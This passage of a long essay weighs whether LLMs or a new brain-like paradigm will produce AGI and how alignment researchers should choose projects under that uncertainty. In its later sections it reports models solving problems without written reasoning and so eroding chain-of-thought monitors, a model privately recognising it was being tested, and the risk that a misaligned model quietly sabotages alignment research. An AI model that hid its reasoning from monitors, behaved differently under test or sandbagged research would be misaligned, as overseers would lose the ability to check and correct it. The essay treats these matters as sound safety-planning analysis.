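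Byrnes's readers also doubted that the brain's method is still undiscovered. One cited a neuroscientist, Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. The reader added that several newer network designs match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another reader answered that these designs might all have the same limit because they share a basic approach. Their similar performance fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right.

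Another objection is that evolution works by small steps, so the brain probably combines many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find them one at a time and add them to LLMs. The first AGI would then be a hybrid, and forecasters could argue for years about whether LLMs had been enough. Byrnes replied that the cortex is the important part, and that LLM developers already know about the other parts that would help them. He also thinks imitation would hold a brain-like system back. For example, if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would get in her way. Greenblatt argued that people do learn by imitation, and that developers would find some way to use human data if it brought results sooner.

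Byrnes expects the new method to need very little computing power, perhaps a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would let thousands of groups attempt it, but his range of 5 to 25 years depends on when somebody thinks of the method.

### What the Riemann proof changes

Some people think that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. In a 2025 reply, Byrnes pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, even though a proof would bring $1 million and lasting fame. He didn't know whether billions of dollars of corporate research would have produced a proof, and he noted that a proof can be hard to find but elegant once found. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis.

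Still, people failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years even though a proof existed, so their failure to find a better kind of AI doesn't show that there isn't one. Byrnes gave other examples, such as wheels on suitcases, which could have appeared many years earlier than they did.

The proof weakens the analogy in other ways. It came only about three months after an earlier Claude model's failed attempt, once AI companies were putting serious resources into mathematics. This supports the people who told Byrnes that enough money would have solved the problem. The proof also does not look like a simple idea that everyone had missed, since it draws on a lot of earlier mathematics and its first version had 17 million lines. Someone may simplify it, but for now it is a poor analogy for a simple core of intelligence.

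It also challenges his view that learning by imitation limits LLMs to roughly what people already know, because Claude helped to produce a proof that no human had. Ruthenis had suggested a more careful version of the same doubt. Even a random generator of proofs would find any proof eventually, so the issue is whether LLMs can reach really new ideas with a feasible amount of computing. The Riemann proof is an imperfect test of this, because Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting and the newest idea may have been his. The Navier-Stokes solution is a better test if, as OpenAI reports, nobody supplied any of the mathematics.

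Together, the two results are strong evidence that LLMs can go beyond existing knowledge in mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. They are much weaker evidence that an LLM could run a company for years, because no program like Lean can check that work. Byrnes could therefore keep his main prediction, but he would need to drop or narrow his argument that LLMs cannot go beyond existing knowledge. If he is right that LLMs will never be enough, the proof is a reason to expect his alternative sooner. He had compared LLMs to ordinary research tools such as Google, but a tool that can outpace a mathematician might help someone work out how the cortex learns.

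### LeCun, Marcus and learning on the job

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are the most prominent sceptics about LLMs, but they disagree about what should come next. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of their views, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, though not LLMs, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun could therefore give a high probability on Barnett's question and a very low one on a question about LLMs. Marcus's answer to Barnett's question would depend on how much of a hybrid has to be deep learning for it to count.

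LeCun restated his doubts in April 2026, when he attacked the industry's bet on LLMs, and Marcus restated his in November, when he argued that current AI couldn't have found the Riemann proof without Alpöge. But the proof also depended on Lean, a rule-following program of the kind that supporters of symbolic methods would want to combine with neural networks. Byrnes would still call the combination an LLM, because he includes tools. So if AGI turns out to be an LLM that relies heavily on such programs, Marcus could say he was right about the method even though Byrnes would have to admit he was wrong.

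The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more practical reason for doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for special training in tasks such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argues that this training would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they aren't. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody can build a training programme for each one.

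A commenter replied that a large group of AI agents could build those programmes. The agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but with tens of thousands of copies at work, they could still learn it faster. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can practise in a thousand wars. It also wouldn't work for many decisions that a company makes only once. Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, and thought human-level learning on the job might take five to ten years.

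### The record of things LLMs supposedly couldn't do

In 2022, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but he said, "There's no text in the world I believe that explains this." Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered the question of what happens to the object.

There are many similar cases. Critics of GPT-2, a model from 2019, said it couldn't reason or show common sense, and later models overcame much of this within a few years. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay in June 2025, a reader who works with mathematics reported that OpenAI's o3 got nontrivial proofs wrong more than 95% of the time. LLMs won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad the next month. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction about video games that was apparently out of date within months. Claude Opus 4.7 finished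 Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and in June a newer Claude model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

These cases are a good reason to distrust claims that LLMs will never do a particular task with a checkable answer, but a much weaker reason to think that LLMs have no limits. Suppose someone lists 20 things that LLMs supposedly can't do, and LLMs will eventually do all but one. For years the record would look the same as if they were going to do all 20. LLMs would do the easiest tasks first in either case, and their failure so far at the last one wouldn't confirm that they will never do it.

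People are also more likely to repeat a failed prediction by a Turing Award winner than a correct warning that LLMs would still have trouble learning on the job three years later. A fair record would need every such claim from a given year, with its exact wording, and nobody seems to have compiled one. The wording matters because LLMs have changed. The o3 reader described one model accurately and made no claim about later ones. LeCun's claim did cover later models, but getting his example right doesn't show that a model understands physical objects in general.

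Optimists have made the opposite mistake of overestimating how much work a model could automate. Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, which it could not. He concludes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that it is reasonable to move the goalposts somewhat, because each success has shown that jobs require more than people had realised. He expects to move them again by 2030. This is fair as long as he also says what would change his mind, which he does by defining AGI as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

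### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 for people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. His estimate of the wait depends on how big the new idea has to be. If it has to be as big as the transformer, which was then nine years old, he gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. If it has to be as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

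The figures come from *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One way to derive them is to assume that today is a random moment in the gap between the last big advance and the next. There is then a 50% chance that at least half the gap has passed. Since nine years have passed so far, the remaining wait would be at most nine years. There is a 25% chance that at least three quarters of the gap has passed, in which case the wait would be at most a third of that, or three years. In general, if t years have passed, the chance that the next advance comes within r years is r/(t + r).

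The distribution has a long tail. The formula gives a 10% chance that the wait for an advance like the transformer will exceed 81 years. It gives only a 38% chance that the wait will be between 5 and 25 years. Byrnes calls that range probable, which implies having information that the formula doesn't use.

Checking the rule against completed gaps provides no evidence about AI, because the rule passes automatically. In any such gap, whatever its length, the remaining wait was shorter than the time already elapsed during exactly half of the years. The rule can still be badly wrong at a particular moment. Alexander's list has a gap from 1967, when researchers developed the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, to deep learning in 2010. In 1968 the rule would have given an even chance of another such advance within a year, but the actual wait was 42 years. In 2009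 it would have given a median wait of 42 years, but the actual wait was one year.

Another method is to assume that big advances come at a constant average rate, so the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. The results depend on where the count begins.

| Method | Chance within three years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, nine years since the transformer | 25% | 9 years |
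| Constant rate, two advances in the 16 years from 2010 | 31% | 5.5 years |
| Constant rate, two advances in the 59 years from 1967 | 10% | 20 years |

Starting the count at 2010 is generous because that period begins with an advance. Starting at 1967 includes decades when the field had far fewer researchers and much weaker computers. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers and help from AI should bring the next advance sooner than Lindy's law implies.

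All these figures are for the next big idea, which might not be the one that AGI needs. It also takes time to turn an idea into a product: ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the data centres now exist. But with even a two-year delay, the idea would have to come within one year for AGI to arrive within three, and the chance of that under the formula is only 1/10.

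Alexander's practical conclusion holds despite most of these objections. Even a 10% chance of a new paradigm within three years is too high to assume that needing one means a long wait. He also expects AI companies to try their existing ideas as soon as scaling stops working, and to resume progress within months. This is more speculative because it assumes that a good enough idea will be available when they need it, which the Lindy calculation leaves uncertain.

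### Biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was built almost entirely on one method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train AGI with something like deep learning. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the model worked:

1. Estimate how much computation AGI would take to train. Cotra used several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs and the total that animals' brains had performed during evolution, and took a weighted average.
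2. Estimate how fast the available computation would grow, as spending rose and chips became cheaper.
3. Add algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less computation. Multiplying this by the growth in computation gives the growth in *effective compute*.
4. Find the date when effective compute reaches the required amount.

The median was in the 2050s. This is close to a solo forecast, since it mostly estimates when one route will succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and objected that a new paradigm could make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then. In that case, a solo date would be too late as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. For example, if deep learning has a 50% chance of success by 2053 and an independent rival has a 30% chance,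 the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%.

Alexander's February 2026 review found that the main error was in the third step. Cotra's model assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured about 200%. Spending and chip prices were fairly close to the forecast. Effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, instead of the forecast 3.6. Alexander says the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant growth, that would take about 22 years at the forecast rate and about 12 at the actual rate.

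| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| As measured | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years' difference, though these dates aren't the model's own, because the model had many other parts. When John Crox put the measured figures into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

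Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecast. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She adjusted this rate downwards because AGI seemed harder to optimise for than a simple test. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements.

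In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast, and that if this number had been higher, she would have changed another to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that there had been only one suitable study. The reader pointed out that Cotra later shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date. Those changes show that the model was flexible, but not why she chose her original numbers.

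More basically, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check this directly until AGI exists, so Alexander was premature in writing that deep learning had succeeded quickly, as opposed to a new paradigm arriving. He can fairly say that deep learning improved much faster than Cotra forecast and that, by his account, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by early 2026.

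### Faster progress and a moving definition

Evidence from late 2026 on whether AI progress is accelerating is mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic withheld much of the most informative evidence from publication. Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The companies may differ in how much they are accelerating, or they may be measuring different things.

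Faster progress on well-specified tasks is also consistent with both sides of the argument about LLMs. Greenblatt would expect to see it on the way to AGI. Byrnes could accept it and reply that founding a company isn't a well-specified task.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in capability than bigger training runs. This makes "current methods" harder to define. The AAAI survey asked about scaling up current approaches, but by Kaplan's account companies also keep changing those approaches. If a question allows only the methods of March 2025, an LLM that reaches AGI in 2030 might not count, but if it allows every later improvement, almost nothing will count as a new paradigm. Zvi reports that people inside the AI industry also expect to need new discoveries, but it isn't clear how big these have to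 be.

In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that people exaggerate the long series of algorithmic improvements to LLMs, and that the real ones come largely from LLMs' dependence on data and computing. He doesn't think a brain-like AI would need such a series. A forecaster who shares his view can count all these improvements as current methods and still expect current methods to fall short.

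LLMs could also fall short of AGI and still help it arrive sooner. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* treats whether LLMs can become AGI and whether they can automate AI research as separate questions. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one that has it. A commenter replied that LLMs would only have to speed up the usual research, so that 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3. In the ten-year example used earlier, a new paradigm had a 39% chance of reaching AGI within ten years if current methods couldn't. If help from LLMs doubled the rate at which a new paradigm reaches AGI from 0.05 to 0.10 a year, that chance would rise to 63%.

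## Choosing alignment research when the paradigm may change

An alignment researcher who spends three years on a method for LLMs is betting that LLMs, or something close to them, will still matter by the end. Few researchers estimate the odds of that, though Paul Christiano in 2016 and Google DeepMind in 2025 at least stated the bet and gave their reasons.

### What researchers assume

In November 2016, some months before the transformer appeared, Christiano called AGI *prosaic* if developers could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. *Prosaic alignment* is alignment research for that kind of AGI. He put the chance that developers would build prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%", but he thought prosaic alignment should probably be the largest focus of alignment research anyway.

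Researchers who want to wait often say they'll deal with alignment when AGI arrives. Christiano answered that if AGI might be prosaic (built without fundamentally new ideas), they may already know roughly what it will look like. Having the AGI to study could make them several times more efficient, but it wouldn't give them an approach if they had none. He also expected any other kind of AGI to reuse many of the same techniques, and so to share some of the same problems. An early AGI is the most likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later.

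He also gave an upper bound on the benefit of waiting. Suppose AGI could take several forms, each needing a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely one has a 40% chance. An hour spent on that form today has a 40% chance of being useful, so someone who waited to learn which form AGI would take would be at most 2.5 times as effective (1/0.4).

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be sure a problem has no solution, and that strong evidence that this one has none would be valuable because it might persuade developers to coordinate or build something else. MIRI started its own project on the question that year. The speaker in MIRI's talk on the project, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, considered it plausible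 that future AGI would have much in common with present-day machine learning, and asked how to make such an AGI behave as intended.

Google DeepMind's version is more detailed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) lists five assumptions behind the company's safety plan. The first, *current paradigm continuation*, is that the current paradigm will remain, for the foreseeable future, the dominant way of making AI more capable. The paper defines this paradigm as methods that combine three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn both into abilities, and inventing algorithms that use both more efficiently. The definition includes LLMs, tools and agent software.

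The assumption would be false if progress with current methods stalled or if a new paradigm replaced them. Shah and colleagues argue that computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress and can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for about five years. They cite an estimate that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's will be feasible by 2030. They also doubt that a new paradigm will replace current methods, because current methods have a head start in money and skilled people, steady progress gives companies little reason to fund alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise. They admit that the rising cost of training makes replacement more likely, because cheaper methods become more attractive.

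Their motive was also practical, because they wanted safety measures that a developer could put in place at any time, including soon. Nobody can design those without some picture of how AGI will work.

If progress with current methods stalls, Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail "relatively gracefully", because AI that has nearly stopped improving is less dangerous. If a new paradigm arrives, they say they will have to fundamentally reconsider the plan. But a stall would give companies a strong reason to look for a new paradigm, so the first scenario might lead to the second.

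Their definition is also too broad to help a researcher identify which projects are likely to stay useful. Their examples of a different paradigm are systems that do hardly any learning and computer emulations of human brains. LeCun's world models would therefore count as part of the current paradigm. Even the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects might count, since it would learn too, though with much less computing power. The assumption could therefore hold even if a large part of today's alignment research stopped working.

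### A rule for comparing projects

To compare two projects, a researcher can go through the paradigms that might produce AGI and multiply three numbers for each one: the chance that it is the paradigm that gets there, how much safety work matters in that case, and how much the project would help. The project's value is the sum:

value = Σ (chance of the paradigm × importance of safety work × help from the project)

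In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a similar reason for working on alignment. He took the share of the future's expected value that people would lose by getting alignment wrong and multiplied it by the amount that extra effort would change that loss.

*Transfer* is the share of a project's value that remains if the paradigm changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that project A looks for warning signs in the internal signals of transformers. It is worth 1 under current methods and 0.2 under a new paradigm, so its transfer is 20%. Project C designs tests of how an AI behaves. It is worth 0.5 under either paradigm, so its transfer is 100%. Assume for now that safety work matters equally under both paradigms.

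In the earlier ten-year example, current methods were responsible for AGI in 58% of the cases where it arrived within ten years and 32% of the cases where it arrived in the following decade.

| Chance that current methods produce AGI | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.664 | 0.5 |
| 37.5% | 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32% | 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.456 | 0.5 |

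So a researcher who wants to be useful in the next decade should choose A, and one preparing for the decade after should choose C, even if they agree about everything else.

The rule needs a credit probability for the years in which people would use the research. Someone who instead used the 39% win probability from the same example, and treated the other 61% as the probability of a new paradigm, would score A at 0.512 and conclude that the projects were almost equal. But in roughly half of that 61%, nobody builds AGI within ten years, and those futures shouldn't count in favour of either project.

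C is better than A by 0.3 if the paradigm changes, and A is better than C by 0.5 if it doesn't. They tie when the odds that current methods reach the target are 0.3 to 0.5, a probability of 37.5%. If safety work matters twice as much under a new paradigm, perhaps because hardly anyone has prepared for it, C's advantage there doubles to 0.6 and the break-even probability rises to about 55%. At a probability of 58%, A's comfortable lead then nearly disappears.

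Christiano's guess about early arrival has the opposite effect, but a small one, because most of the arrivals in the example are already early. Over the first 20 years, current methods get 52% of the credit. Counting the first ten years ten times as heavily raises that to 57%.

These figures ignore everyone else who works on the same thing. *Reverse engineering*, a page from an online review of safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time people are trying to work out how neural networks compute their answers. The next person to join a field of that size probably adds less than the tenth person did. In one simple model of *diminishing returns*, each doubling of the staff adds the same benefit, so one more person adds an amount proportional to the project's value divided by the number of people already on it.

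Suppose 150 people work on projects like A and 50 on projects like C. At 58%, an extra person on A is worth 0.664/150, or about 0.0044, and an extra person on C is worth 0.5/50, or 0.01. The newcomer should choose C, even though A-type work is more valuable overall. In this model, A is the better choice only while it has less than about 1.3 times as many people as C.

I wouldn't lean hard on such a model, and no reader should: -- 

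a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and a large one offers tools and experienced colleagues. A researcher's own skills can easily outweigh a factor of two.

### What the work depends on

Most alignment projects depend on a specific feature of current AI rather than on deep learning as a whole. That feature could disappear while deep learning continues, or remain if another approach replaces deep learning.

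| What the work needs | Example | Still useful if | Loses most of its value if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a network's internals | Finding the signals that accompany a lie | Another deep network replaces the transformer | AGI isn't a neural network, or its developer lets nobody look inside |
| Reasoning written in text | A monitor that reads a model's steps | A new design still has to write in order to think | Models do their hardest thinking without writing |
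| Training on language | Teaching a model from written principles | A text-trained model uses some other mechanism than attention | AGI learns mainly from video or its own experience |
| Only observable behaviour | Testing whether an AI sabotages a task | Almost any system replaces LLMs | The AI recognises the tests, or nobody gets to test it in time |

Some methods need two of these features at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal signals into English. One copy of the model turns the signals into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the signals from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which that model internally represented its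 situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

The tool needs access to a model's internals, and the model must be able to write. A network trained only on video would provide that access but couldn't write. Researchers might get around this by attaching a separate language model, but they would have to show that the descriptions were still informative.

A new design can also make research more useful. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret with ordinary design improvements that engineers had made for other reasons, using the same training data and network size. Cammarata calls the broader theory a working hypothesis, but the result is a good reason not to assume that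 every design change lowers the value of studying a network's internals.

Research into general principles should transfer best if the paradigm changes. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, from the same online review, lists a small research area devoted to finding a theory of learning that covers both people and AI. Such a theory could apply to brain-like AI as well as to LLMs. The review counts six papers in this area, compared with 15 on methods for adjusting a model's internal signals directly. However, a theory general enough to cover everything may be of little use for understanding any particular system.

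### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Companies often use one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and written reasoning, and can stop that model before it causes harm. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how this kind of oversight was likely to erode. By December its tests of unreleased models had found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

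One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems any earlier model had solved would take about six minutes.

This makes a monitor that depends on written reasoning less reliable, but it isn't a new paradigm, so a forecaster who gave deep learning a 95% chance of producing the first AGI has no reason to change the figure. The monitor still has some use, because the projects that would worry a safety team most take much longer than forty minutes of mathematics, and models may still have to write things down during them.

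In MIRI's research agenda on machine learning, Taylor (2016) called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends critically on the AI's inability to come up with a particular strategy. That principle could have warned alignment researchers about relying on reading a model's reasoning. This method depends on a similar inability, because it works best while the model can't do hard tasks without writing. It may still be worth using, but at some point it will stop being useful, and nobody knows when.

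Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its plans partly for this reason. The team used to aim to explain completely how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These changes make it more urgent to build monitors that inspect internal signals directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from complete explanations by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

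So when one assumption failed, work that rests on another became more valuable. A shorter horizon also reduces the paradigm risk. In the ten-year example, the chance that a new paradigm produces AGI within the first two years is only about 9%. But research that takes longer to become useful then gets less attention, and that research is the most exposed to a change of paradigm.

### Byrnes's case for neglected work

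Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in the field are counting on LLMs. Even someone who thinks he is probably wrong about LLMs could agree that too few people are preparing for the brain-like AI he expects.

The example can also include a project B, which is worth 1 if brain-like AI produces the first AGI and nothing otherwise. If brain-like AI accounts for half of the 42% that doesn't go to current methods, B is worth 0.21, much less than A or C. But if 95 people work on A and five on B, an extra person is worth 0.664/95, or 0.007, on A and 0.21/5, or 0.042, on B, which is six times as much. B would remain the better choice for a newcomer as long as brain-like AI had more than about a 3.5% chance. The best division of all 100 people would put about 76 on A and 24 on B.

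That calculation overstates the value of B. It assumes that people can make progress on the safety of a kind of AI that nobody has built. If they can't, an extra researcher adds nothing, even if few others are working on the problem. Some of the work on LLMs would also transfer to brain-like AI.

His argument about planning ahead doesn't depend on crowding. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once a brain-like method looks impressive, it could be only 0 to 30 person-years of further research from superintelligence. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months. Researchers would therefore have to solve the alignment problem before the new method seemed relevant to anyone else.

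Shah and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Another of their five assumptions is that AI's abilities won't make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow steadily. If they're right, DeepMind can wait for evidence of a new paradigm and then revise its plan. The two sides could agree on the chance of a paradigm shift and still choose different projects, because they disagree about how much warning there would be.

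### Whether current AI will align its successor

A common reply to Byrnes is that LLMs will help invent and align whatever replaces them. On this view, researchers should focus on making LLMs trustworthy and leave the next paradigm to them. Shah and colleagues call a version of this *bootstrapping*, in which already aligned AI systems align the next ones better than people could. They expect that for safety research to keep up, AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking.

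If bootstrapping works, much more than 20% of project A's value carries over to the next paradigm. With a 32% chance that current methods reach the target, A was worth 0.456 and C 0.5. But if A makes LLMs trustworthy enough to solve the next paradigm's problems, A is worth 1 there as well. A chance of about 8% that this happens is enough to make A worth as much as C.

Not all work on LLMs would have that effect. As Shah and colleagues point out, security and monitoring are meant to stop a badly aligned model from causing severe harm, but they don't make it do its best work. Such a model could still deliberately do poor alignment research, and people might not notice because new research is hard to check. So bootstrapping is a much stronger reason to work on giving models the right goals than to work on containing them.

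Byrnes gave two answers. He compared LLMs to ordinary research tools, a comparison the recent proofs have weakened. He also said that even if LLMs did find the new paradigm largely by themselves, the world before the shift was a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers were already working on. He wanted to know what would happen after the shift.

Lean could check every step of the Navier-Stokes and Riemann proofs, but no program can check whether a plan for aligning a new kind of AI is sound. LLMs might well speed up the discovery of a new paradigm more than the search for a way to align it, because a better test score is easy to recognise. Shah and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether AI will help capabilities or alignment research more in the long run. If it helps capabilities more, the second answer stands, and people will have less time to prepare than they would have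 had without LLMs.

### Early work and late work

A researcher also has to decide when to work on a problem. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people can't see the details of a distant danger, so early work often addresses the wrong risk or takes the wrong approach. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

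Ord's tenth differs from Christiano's ceiling because Ord counted more kinds of waste. If current methods have a 58% chance, knowing the paradigm in advance would make research at most 1.7 times as effective. Ord also counted the possibility that somebody else might have done the work anyway, or that later tools could have made it easy. Better tools matter more now that AI can write most of the code for an experiment.

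Other effects favour starting early. Ord lists changing a movement's direction, improving one's own skills, and recruiting people, all of which bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. He also mentions *serial depth*, where each stage of a project has to wait for the one before it, so adding people doesn't speed up the work much. Developing a theory of how to align brain-like AI may be an example, which would be a reason for a few people to start now even if most shouldn't. Ord is least certain about serial depth, and notes that business examples suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

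He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. That decade has now passed, and the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system is 2030. Someone who accepted his argument in 2014 should therefore be doing much more research on specific risks today.

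*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason for early work. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and more people will probably join the field later. If the risk comes early, few people will have worked on it, and because extra work has diminishing returns, each person's work will have mattered more.

Suppose that researchers will have done 300 person-years of work if AGI arrives in 2030 and 3,000 if it arrives in 2045. If each doubling of total work adds the same benefit, an extra person-year now is worth ten times as much in the 2030 case. If 2030 has a 20% chance and 2045 has 80%, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected value and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value comes from the less likely date. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* also concludes that people may be investing too little in scenarios where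 AI comes soon, because they won't be able to go back and prepare for them.

If AGI arrives early, it is more likely to come from current methods. That is a reason to do research on them, but it doesn't support every such project. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute's grant summary for Cotton-Barratt's project, supports building long-term research skills, on the expectation that superintelligent AI will use different architectures from those of the time. Both arguments can be right, and together they favour early work that will transfer to new architectures.

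The least reliable premise is that the field will grow. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, cites an estimate that funding in the effective altruism movement grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. It names the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022. If fewer people than expected work on a problem later, each hour of work then is worth more, which weakens the case for working on it now.

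Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about dates matters even more for groups than for individuals, because a group can hold a portfolio. One person usually does better by specialising. A funder with 50 grants can pay for work on LLMs, behaviour tests and brain-like AI, so no single researcher needs to hedge.

### Choosing a project

A researcher can turn all this into a short procedure. For example, Maya is choosing between two hypothetical projects, a better monitor for written reasoning and a set of behaviour tests.

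1. **State the assumption as a feature and a date.** Maya's monitor assumes that in 2029 the best models will still have to write out their reasoning to complete a dangerous task that takes a day or more. "LLMs will continue" would be too vague, because they could continue and stop writing.
2. **Estimate transfer.** She imagines several successors, including an LLM that thinks silently and a model trained on video, and asks someone who works on other designs to check her guesses. She decides that the monitor is worth 1 if the assumption holds and 0.1 if it fails, and that the tests are worth 0.4 either way.
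3. **Find the break-even probability.** The monitor is better by 0.6 if the assumption holds, and the tests are better by 0.3 if it fails. The projects tie at odds of 0.3 to 0.6, or 33%.
4. **Compare it with a forecast.** Maya gives the assumption a 50% chance, so the monitor scores 0.55 and the tests 0.4. She then checks how many people already work on each. With the simple model of diminishing returns, she should choose the tests if the monitor has more than about 1.4 times as many people.
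5. **Name the signs that would change the plan.** Each one needs a threshold that somebody could check, and a response. If new evidence lowers her 50% to 25%, the monitor's score falls to 0.325 and she should switch.

The signs will differ between projects. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

| Sign | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model solves problems that take a strong student a full day, without writing any steps | Monitors that read reasoning | Move to internal signals or behaviour |
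| A system trained mainly on video matches the best LLMs across most office work | Methods that need training on language | Estimate transfer again for each project |
| LLMs make no progress for two years on long projects without supervision | The chance that current methods suffice | Lower the credit probability and recalculate |
| A small team gets striking results from a new learning algorithm with very little computing power | The expectation of a long warning | Move people to the new method immediately |

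If Byrnes is right about the 30 person-years, only people who were already studying that kind of AI when the last sign appeared would have time to respond. A funder who gives his view even a modest chance of being right should therefore pay a few such researchers before the sign appears.
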